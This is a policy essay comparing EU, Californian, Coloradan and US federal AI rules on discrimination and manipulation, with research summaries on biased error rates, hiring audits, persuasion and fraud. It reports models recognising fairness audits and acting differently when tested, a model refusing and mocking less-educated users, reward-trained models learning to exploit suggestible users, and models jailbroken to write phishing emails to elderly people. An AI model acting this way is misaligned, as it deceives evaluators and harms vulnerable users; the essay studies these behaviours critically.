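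Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four risks whose description mentions personalised targeting. It covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, including by exploiting protected characteristics. A model that helped a fraudster deceive one pensioner would probably not qualify for that alone. The code therefore sets a higher threshold than Article 5, under which significant harm to one ordinary person is enough.

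Signatories must check whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk, a step not required for the four listed risks. A signatory first compiles a list of possible systemic risks under five headings, one of which is fundamental rights. The code gives examples to draw on, including non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and non-human welfare, among many others. The signatory then checks whether each risk fits the Act's definition, including the requirement that it be specific to advanced capabilities. Only risks that fit are fully analyzed, and the company must then decide whether they are low enough to release the model. When the meaning of these lists is in doubt, signatories are supposed to interpret them in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk, which means considering probability and severity again.

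Discrimination was more prominent in the first draft, from November 2024, which listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. The third draft, from March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights to an optional list, from which providers were to select them only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. In the final text, signatories must at least draw on the examples when they compile their own lists. This requirement is a little stronger than the third draft's but much weaker than the first's.

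The drafters defended the change partly by saying that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". Supporters of the third draft also argued that systemic risks must result from high-impact capabilities, that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models, and that compliance would be easier if the code resembled companies' existing safety frameworks. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter from groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, answers these three arguments.

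The drafters have a good case about capabilities, based on the Act's wording. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and the models' reach matters only as one way such a risk can have a large impact. A company doesn't need a frontier model to rank job applicants unfairly. Critics can point to the Act's preamble, which names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of general-purpose models. They also have some evidence that bias can grow with capability. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites research that found larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against people who speak it.

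The argument that other laws fill the gap is weaker. Most of the AI Act's duties to protect rights apply to finished systems, and a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model may be unable to fix that model. The Act's risk-management duty covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users technical information. The drafters also relied on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in 2026, but legislators have since delayed those rules by 16 months for hiring and credit.

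On ease of compliance, the open letter replies that all but one of the company frameworks the drafters cited failed to meaningfully address human rights. If the code follows those frameworks, companies will have partly decided which harms regulators count.

The code addresses correlated failure only indirectly. When signatories look for sources of systemic risk, they may consider how many businesses use the model and how it interacts with other AI systems. They also consider whether a risk could set off a chain reaction. Another characteristic, "asymmetric impact", refers to a few people or events causing disproportionate damage, not to unequal harm. The code doesn't require signatories to estimate how often the products built on their models would fail together, or whether they would fail the same people.

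### California's threshold for catastrophe

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has a much higher threshold than the EU's rules on serious incidents. It requires the developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing "catastrophic risk". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out the definition. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer's model must contribute materially to this, by doing one of the following:

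- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

Suppose a frontier model, acting on its own, steals $2,000 from each of a million people. Theft is on the list and the total loss is $2 billion, but the harm counts only if the million thefts form a "single incident". The definition does not specify when separate thefts count as one incident. If these thefts don't, the law does not cover the loss, even though it is larger than the one the law was written to prevent.

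The wrongly refused borrowers in the lending example would not count, however many there were. They lost an opportunity rather than property, and the harm did not involve an AI-built weapon, one of the listed crimes or a model escaping control.

A failure that strikes many institutions at once may be a "single incident" and still not count under the law. Suppose hospitals all rely on one model, and an ordinary software fault kills 200 of their patients in a day. The death toll is four times the threshold, but the fault fits none of the listed types of conduct. Financial crashes are hard to count for another reason, which is that the law does not treat a fall in share value as property loss.

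The rules on reporting incidents cover smaller harms. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and somebody is injured or killed, the developer must report it within 15 days, even if there was only one victim.

Legislators had reasons to keep the law narrow. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and the new bill's supporters dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to answer its opponents. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The committee argued that each type of conduct on the list had previously required expert knowledge. A single incident is also easier to identify and trace to a model than harm that builds up over years, which helps a law that relies on reporting.

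Legislators had considered other harms. The committee's analysis discusses bias, and warns that a flaw in one model could cause systemic failures among hospitals and financial firms that rely on the same few models. In his veto message, Newsom had criticised the 2024 bill for not taking into account whether a system makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and SB 53 doesn't take this into account either.

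New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to match California's law more closely.

### Colorado and federal discrimination policy

Colorado's 2024 AI act focused on systematic harm. It required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, lending and housing. The act never took effect, and the state replaced it in May 2026. The new law removes the duty to prevent such discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and no longer requires companies to carry out annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Robert Rodriguez, the state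 senator who sponsored the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News's *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The law that replaced the Colorado AI Act covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It relies on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Colorado's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

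This shifts attention from patterns to individual decisions. A person rejected by ten employers might learn ten times that software had influenced the result, and nobody would have to compare the ten decisions or find out who else had been rejected. The law still addresses discrimination to some extent. Holland & Knight (2026) note that it voids contract terms that would make one party cover the cost of another's discriminatory use of these tools, so a vendor and its customer cannot use such terms to shift liability to each other.

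Federal policy has also moved away from addressing systematic harm. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended that. The four-fifths rule, which compares groups' selection rates, is a rough test for disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing this doctrine a low priority (Executive Order 14281).

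The order cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, so rejected applicants can still sue employers over disparate impact. But these lawsuits need statistics about how other applicants fared, which an agency can demand but a single applicant rarely has. The order therefore weakens enforcement most where an algorithm disadvantages a group without anyone intending it, since victims of open prejudice are more likely to have their own evidence.

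### Harms that are hard to quantify

Kaminski argues that risk regulation can overlook some harms because it works best on those that people can measure. Regulators can count car crashes and incorrect doses of medicine, but they have more trouble measuring a loss of dignity or autonomy, or the fear that leaked data will lead to identity theft years later.

Some measurements also depend on political choices that may look purely technical. Lawyers disagree about whether equality means treating everyone the same or correcting for existing disadvantages, and these views can support different tests of fairness. An engineer who chooses a test and a passing score takes a side in that dispute. Kaminski worries that such decisions escape democratic control.

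For example, she cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who noted that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks in its assessments because it could not quantify the risk. Engineers can estimate the probability of equipment failures from past records, but attackers choose when to strike and adapt to defences. An assessor who insists on numbers could therefore include random accidents and leave out deliberate attacks, which is very close to the criticism of AI regulators.

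Ease of measurement doesn't explain the AI rules' priorities well. The EU's code requires every signatory to assess the risk that humans will lose control of an advanced model, though nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. An employer can easily calculate the rates at which it selects men and women, yet the code lists discrimination only as an example, not as a mandatory risk. All four mandatory risks could be disastrous in the worst case, which seems to explain their priority better. Kaminski herself acknowledges that nearly all the AI laws and proposals she studied tried to address bias and discrimination.

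Her argument about remedies is stronger. Risk regulation aims to prevent harm and typically gives victims no compensation when prevention fails. Someone who loses a job offer because of a faulty model gains little from learning that the developer followed a sound risk-management process.

Defenders of narrow AI laws reply that other laws already cover the remaining harms. A lender that discriminates by race breaks the law whether it uses a neural network or a clerk. Consumer law forbids deceptive sales practices, and the EU's data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many important decisions that a machine makes alone. California clarified in regulations that took effect in October 2025 that its employment-discrimination rules apply to automated hiring tools. If AI laws repeated these protections, companies would face two sets of rules for the same conduct.

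This is a good defence of any single law, but only if the other laws work. Kaminski doubts that US tort law, which lets people sue for many kinds of injury, would compensate victims of AI-related privacy harms, because causes are hard to prove and many of the harms are small and cumulative. Discrimination law usually protects people only on grounds such as race, sex or disability. It would not help the Williams College graduates in Creel and Hellman's example, whom every bank refuses because of a quirk in the data, unless the quirk correlated with one of those grounds.

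### The rules applied to the ten lenders

The lending example shows where the rules overlap and where they leave gaps. In the table, the AI Act and code columns assume the lenders operate in the EU, and the SB 53 column assumes they operate in California.

| What happens | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | SB 53 | Discrimination law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of applicants face a higher error rate | Bias checks from December 2027 | Only if a frontier model is involved and its provider identifies the risk as systemic | Not counted | Counted if the errors disadvantage a protected group |
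| One algorithm refuses the same people everywhere | Bias checks, but no count of refusals across lenders | Same condition | Not counted | Same condition, with each lender judged separately |
| Someone sells the lenders a blacklist | Outside the manipulation bans | Not counted | Not counted | Counted if the list selects people on protected grounds |
| A shared system refuses everyone for a day | Robustness rules from December 2027 | Possible, if a frontier model causes it | Not counted | Not counted |

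The law protects people most clearly from targeted harm that works through manipulation or abusive images, because the AI Act bans both without requiring many victims. Privacy and credit-reporting laws cover the blacklist better, since they can give people a right to correct false information about themselves. These gaps are therefore less serious than they appear in the table.

The claim that AI rules neglect systematic harm is too strong for Europe but has become more accurate for the United States. EU legislators wrote detailed rules about bias and then delayed them. Colorado repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before anyone had to comply with it, and the federal government has told its agencies to stop giving priority to unintentional discrimination. In both places, the law gives much less protection to people whom a model repeatedly misjudges for reasons unrelated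 to a protected characteristic.

AI laws offer weak protection against simultaneous failures. The EU requires each high-risk system to withstand errors and faults, but that doesn't stop every lender from depending on the same one. Financial regulators have their own rules for shared suppliers, which give bank customers more protection than the table shows, but job applicants generally have no such extra protection.

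The clearest omission is systemic rejection. All these laws call for assessing a system, a company or an incident, and none requires anyone to count how many companies have turned down the same person. Each of the ten lenders knows only about its own refusals, so a regulator would have to combine their records to find the 10,000 people whom all ten refused.

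## Error rates that differ between groups

An assessor with complete records of a single system can still miss a group that the system serves badly. Suppose the system serves 100,000 people and makes an error for 1.5% of the 95,000 people in the larger group and 11.5% of the 5,000 in the smaller one. That is 1,425 errors plus 575, or 2,000 in all, for an overall error rate of 2%. If the company's limit is 3%, the system passes, although people in the smaller group are nearly eight times as likely to suffer an error.

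A group's errors affect the average less when the group is smaller. If the group made up 1% of users instead of 5%, its error rate could be 51.5% and the overall rate would still be 2%. Averages also give developers little reason to fix the problem. When the smaller group is 5% of users, cutting the larger group's error rate by a tenth of a percentage point improves the average as much as cutting the smaller group's by 1.9 points.

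Reporting each group separately helps only if the test is large enough. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 50 from the smaller group. If six of them suffered errors, the group's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

### Where the gaps come from

Sometimes the training data has too few examples of a group. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong about 12% of the time overall, but 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. The companies had not published their training data, but about 80% or more of the faces in two standard research collections were lighter-skinned. After the companies updated their programs, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned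 women had halved to about 17%, and Microsoft's had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, so most of the gap had been avoidable.

Language models have a similar weakness in languages with little training text. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that models trained mostly on English make more errors, and are less safe, in languages such as Swahili and Burmese.

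More data doesn't help if the model is predicting the wrong thing. US hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and it ranked them by how much their treatment was likely to cost. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. An auditor who compared predicted and actual costs would have found little wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the problem would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

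Developers often delete race and sex from the inputs to prevent discrimination, but other inputs can stand in for them. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental résumé-screening tool using ten years of past applications, mostly from men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers removed those effects but couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't use other stand-ins, and Amazon disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

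Language models can use more stand-ins for demographic identity because they read whole documents. According to research cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a résumé's wording can reveal demographic identity even after someone has removed the identifying details, and models make racially biased decisions based on dialect alone. A model can also favour people for traits that correlate with social class. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a hiring study in which models still preferred graduates of prestigious schools after training had reduced their demographic biases.

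The remaining cause is feedback from past decisions. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so a model that sends officers wherever past records show the most crime will keep sending them back. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran an algorithm from the company PredPol on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimates from survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac simulated extra patrols discovering extra crimes, the algorithm concentrated even more on the same areas. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing budget cuts, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that year.

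Lenders face a less visible version of this problem because they see whether the people they accept repay, but not whether the people they refuse would have repaid. If a model wrongly refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, the lender will have no repayment records from there with which to correct the error.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, US employment agencies adopted a rule of thumb for deciding which differences in selection rates between groups deserve attention. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom an employer selects. The employer divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below four fifths, or 80%, usually indicates adverse impact. *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives an example in which an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants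 (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The ratio is 30/60, or 50%, well below the threshold.

A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if both groups really had the same selection rate. The usual method divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example, z is 0.30/0.097, or about 3.1, which is above the 1.96 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level.

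The table compares this case with a smaller one from the same guidelines and with the system described at the start of the section, assuming that every applicant is qualified and so every error is a wrongful rejection.

| Selected in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80 and 12 of 40 | 60% and 30% | 50% | about 0.2% |
| 16 of 80 and 3 of 20 | 20% and 15% | 75% | about 60% |
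| 93,575 of 95,000 and 4,425 of 5,000 | 98.5% and 88.5% | 90% | practically zero |

In the second row, the ratio falls below 80%, but hiring one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant would reverse the gap. Agencies would not normally infer adverse impact from such small numbers. In the third row, the ratio is well above 80% even though the smaller group is nearly eight times as likely to be rejected. The rule is based on selection rates, so it can miss a large difference in rejection rates when almost everyone is selected. Under the regulation as published by the EEOC (2024), a smaller difference in selection rates can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

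An early statistical critique, *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, found that the rule can produce large errors in both directions. If one group has 80 applicants, another has 20, and both have a true selection rate of 20%, the smaller group's observed rate would fall below four fifths of the larger group's about a third of the time by chance.

The EEOC guidelines also don't require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. The EEOC's rationale is that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. But suppose 100 people from each of four subgroups apply, and the employer selects 60% of white women and Black men but 40% of white men and Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, although Black women's rate is only two thirds of white women's.

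A finding of adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer can defend a test by showing that it predicts job performance or is otherwise justified. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how these principles applied to AI tools used for hiring and promotion.

The federal government has since turned against the guidelines. An executive order first made this kind of enforcement a low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department argues that they pressured employers to discriminate by race. In the first example, an employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule by hiring eight more Black applicants without improving its selection test. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the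 guidelines from its own regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to finish rescinding its interpretive rules in November 2026, effective January 2027.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), the former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows replies that the legal question is whether a test measures what the job requires. That is a good answer to the charge that the law simply demands equal numbers, but the temptation to adjust the numbers remains. Applicants can still sue, and in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

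### When fairness measures conflict

A lender accused of rejecting one group more often might reply that people in that group default more often. That reply has a mathematical basis, because if two groups have different default rates, an imperfect model generally cannot make all the common measures of fairness equal for both groups at once.

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for loans, and 200 in Group A and 400 in Group B would default. The lender's model identifies the same share of defaulters in both groups, and the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted is also the same.

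| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Defaulters refused | 150 (75%) | 300 (75%) |
| Total refusals | 200 | 400 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| Good borrowers wrongly refused | 50 of 800 (6.25%) | 100 of 600 (16.7%) |

Good borrowers in Group B are still more than twice as likely to be refused. The lender could equalise that rate, but only by making the model less equal on one of the other two measures. Alexandra Chouldechova derived the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

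wrongful refusal rate = [d/(1 − d)] × [(1 − v)/v] × c

Here d is the share of the group that would default, v is the share of refusals that are correct, and c is the share of those who would default that are refused. If v and c are the same for both groups, their wrongful refusal rates can match only if d is also the same or every refusal is correct.

Differing error rates were central to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. The developer replied that a given score was about equally predictive for both races. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the two groups.

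So a gap in one error rate doesn't by itself prove that a developer was careless. Somebody has to decide which errors matter most, and a person wrongly refused a loan may reasonably disagree with the lender about that. But the objection doesn't excuse every gap. IBM reduced its errors for darker-skinned women without choosing between definitions of fairness, because a better program can improve several measures at once. The recorded base rates can also be wrong, since arrest records depend partly on where police look for crime and medical spending records depend partly on who gets treated.

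### Résumés that differ only in the name

Researchers can avoid the base-rate problem by giving a model identical applications under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models this way. They matched fictitious candidates to about 6,000 real US job advertisements and asked the models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

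GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps disappeared after a correction for testing so many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

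Here too, averages can hide effects on individuals. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or about 15%. It favored the Black candidate in most of these, which produced the three-point gap, but favored the white candidate in roughly 1,460. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) likewise found that changing the name on a résumé could have extreme effects that aggregate measures miss.

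Human recruiters are biased as well. Gao and colleagues modelled their test on an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. The companies' contact rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with white names than for those with Black names. On this evidence, replacing the average recruiter with GPT-3.5-turbo might have made racial discrimination slightly worse, while using GPT-5.4-mini instead might have reduced it. An assessor who compares a model only with perfect fairness could therefore keep a more biased human process.

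The comparison is rough because real recruiters see more than a short profile and a model's answers depend on its instructions. A model that favours Black candidates still discriminates. Better predictions also don't necessarily narrow gaps between groups. Gao and colleagues cite research on credit markets which found that machine learning improved overall accuracy but widened racial disparities, because some groups gained more than others.

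Realistic instructions can bring out biases that simple tests miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details to hiring prompts, such as company names, descriptions of company culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably prevent this. Changing the models' internal processing worked better, usually reducing the gaps to under 1%.

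The most careful negative result comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), for which Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance between white applicants and other groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tested the actions of AI agents, 4 of 34 results remained significant after a similar correction.

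Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can easily recognize ordinary audits. When they showed a model the same application under four names, it always ranked the four equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore disguised other tests by mixing applications of different quality, and models then offered that explanation only 2% of the time. In these disguised rankings, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

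Their result doesn't rule out discrimination in real hiring. They used short, simple prompts, and Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps after adding context, though in older models. Names are also only one clue to a person's background. The hiring test was precise enough to rule out a fairly small ranking penalty for Black applicants, but the lending and triage tests were not.

### Worse answers for some users

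Language models can also treat people unequally when they answer questions. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native English speakers. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography, and some of its refusals mocked their English. Among highly educated users, nationality made little difference to how well GPT-4 or Llama 3 performed, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

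Despite the paper's title, the harm is systematic rather than targeted, because nobody designed these models to give such users worse answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback during training may be part of the cause. If raters who know little about a topic reward answers that match their own beliefs, a model may learn to tell people what they expect instead of what is true. That would be another case of training on the wrong target, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

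The biographies were often caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way, but later research has found related effects. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reported that Claude models were less accurate for users described as having a basic reading level, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied less between users than Claude 3 Sonnet did.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used a more natural signal, the quality of the user's English. They had a model translate real requests in Chinese into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but poorly organised requests with limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. Improving one aspect of fluency by one point on a four-point scale raised the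 quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. By comparison, making a model ten times larger raised quality by about 0.21 points.

The differences are modest, and the replies were scored by another language model that agreed only moderately with human judges. Some of the gap may reflect less informative requests, which would get worse answers whoever wrote them. But a person with limited English faces the same disadvantage in every conversation. Zhou and colleagues measured only the first reply, so their scores leave out the time a user loses if they have to keep correcting the model.

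## Manipulation and exploitation of particular people

Some AI harms involve picking people out. A fraudster can use AI to find and deceive victims, and a developer can train a model in a way that rewards it for exploiting its most suggestible users. A model can also do worse work when a prompt mentions a particular group or subject, whether or not anyone intended this. By contrast, when a model gives weaker answers to people with limited English, nobody has picked those people out.

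### AI-written fraud

To defraud a particular person, a fraudster chooses a target, learns something about them, writes a convincing message, keeps the conversation going and collects the money. Language models can do much of the research and nearly all of the writing.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested the early steps of such exploitation on 101 volunteers. It used spear phishing, which means sending someone a deceptive email based on information about them. Among volunteers who received emails that an AI system had researched and written without help, 54% clicked the link. The rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, 56% for emails the AI wrote with a person's help, and 12% in a control group.

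The groups had only about 25 people each, so a real difference between the AI and the experts could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also doesn't show how much the personal details mattered, because the control emails may have been less convincing in other ways.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They had agreed to join a study about emails, and each received one to three of the phishing emails. About 11% clicked, and a web page then told them about the experiment, so nobody lost money. Since the researchers sent no emails to younger people, the result doesn't show that older people are easier to deceive. The 11% also can't be compared with the 54%, because the emails and the volunteers were different.

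Cheap AI may also change whom fraudsters choose. Suppose a successful fraud brings in £1,000 and works on 1% of the general public, but on 5% of the people on a list of recently bereaved pensioners. If each approach costs £20 of a fraudster's time, the fraudster loses an average of £10 per person by approaching the general public and makes £30 per person by approaching the pensioners. If AI cuts the cost to £1, the general public becomes profitable too, at £9 per person, while the profit from the pensioners rises to £49.

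Fraudsters can now profit from approaching everybody. The pensioners are no safer than before, and they are still defrauded five times as often as other people, but most victims may now come from outside the list. Regulators who think fraud happens only to vulnerable people would miss this change.

### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

The best evidence so far suggests that personal data does little to make AI more persuasive, at least in politics, despite a common fear that AI will use it to find the argument that works on each person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the change in people's views. Better instructions made the models up to 27% more persuasive,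 and further training up to 51%. Both worked largely by getting the models to present more information, and both made that information less accurate.

Volume also seems to explain why AI is now more persuasive than skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

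The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones did. The share of false claims people heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

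This is worrying for fraud, since a fraudster doesn't need true claims or much knowledge of the victim. But it gives little support to the idea that AI's advantage comes from finding each person's weak spot. The models' lead over humans was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. It was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among the better informed (5.4). The participants were adults who had signed up for online surveys, so the results may not hold for someone with dementia or having a psychotic episode.

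Conversations can change behaviour as well as opinions. In another of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over a control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. However, a pound is a small amount, and neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later. The models' effect on political views had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9, after five to ten months.

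All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to change their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

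Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. That seems right for political opinions. The gap between 1 and 21 points may be partly due to timing, since the effect of an open conversation would probably fade. It may also arise because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If so, covert persuasion could work better on subjects they raise every day.

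Shopping is one such subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, and some of the chatbots promoted these. Persuasion by chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book. The difference from the political experiment makes sense, because the shoppers were looking for a recommendation and had little reason to resist one.

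In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in real life as in experiments, we should be able to see its effects by now, and we can't. This argument is strong for elections, where a large effect would be hard to miss, but much weaker for fraud, because a thousand pensioners could lose their savings without any visible change in public opinion.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. Most of the political experiments measured something closer to persuasion, even though some of the models' claims were false. Their finding that tailoring adds little may therefore not apply to fraud in which the caller knows the name of the victim's grandson. The most useful personal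 data for fraud may be the data that helps criminals choose whom to approach and whom to impersonate.

### Models that learn to exploit suggestible users

A model can also learn to treat some people badly without instructions from a fraudster. Developers often train models on human ratings to make answers people like more common. The raters are usually paid, but companies can also use ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These cost nothing and reflect what customers enjoy, but some users enjoy answers that harm them.

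A model trained for high user ratings might learn to harm only suggestible users. Suppose 2% of users are suggestible and want a chatbot to encourage their gambling. They rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 3 and honest advice 8.

| What the model does | Rating from suggestible users | Rating from everyone else | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
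| Gives everyone honest advice | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone to gamble | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Encourages only suggestible users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouraging only the suggestible users gives the highest average, however rare they are. If the model couldn't tell users apart, encouragement would raise the average only when more than about 56% of them were suggestible. So in this example, exploiting a small minority raises the average only because the model can recognise them.

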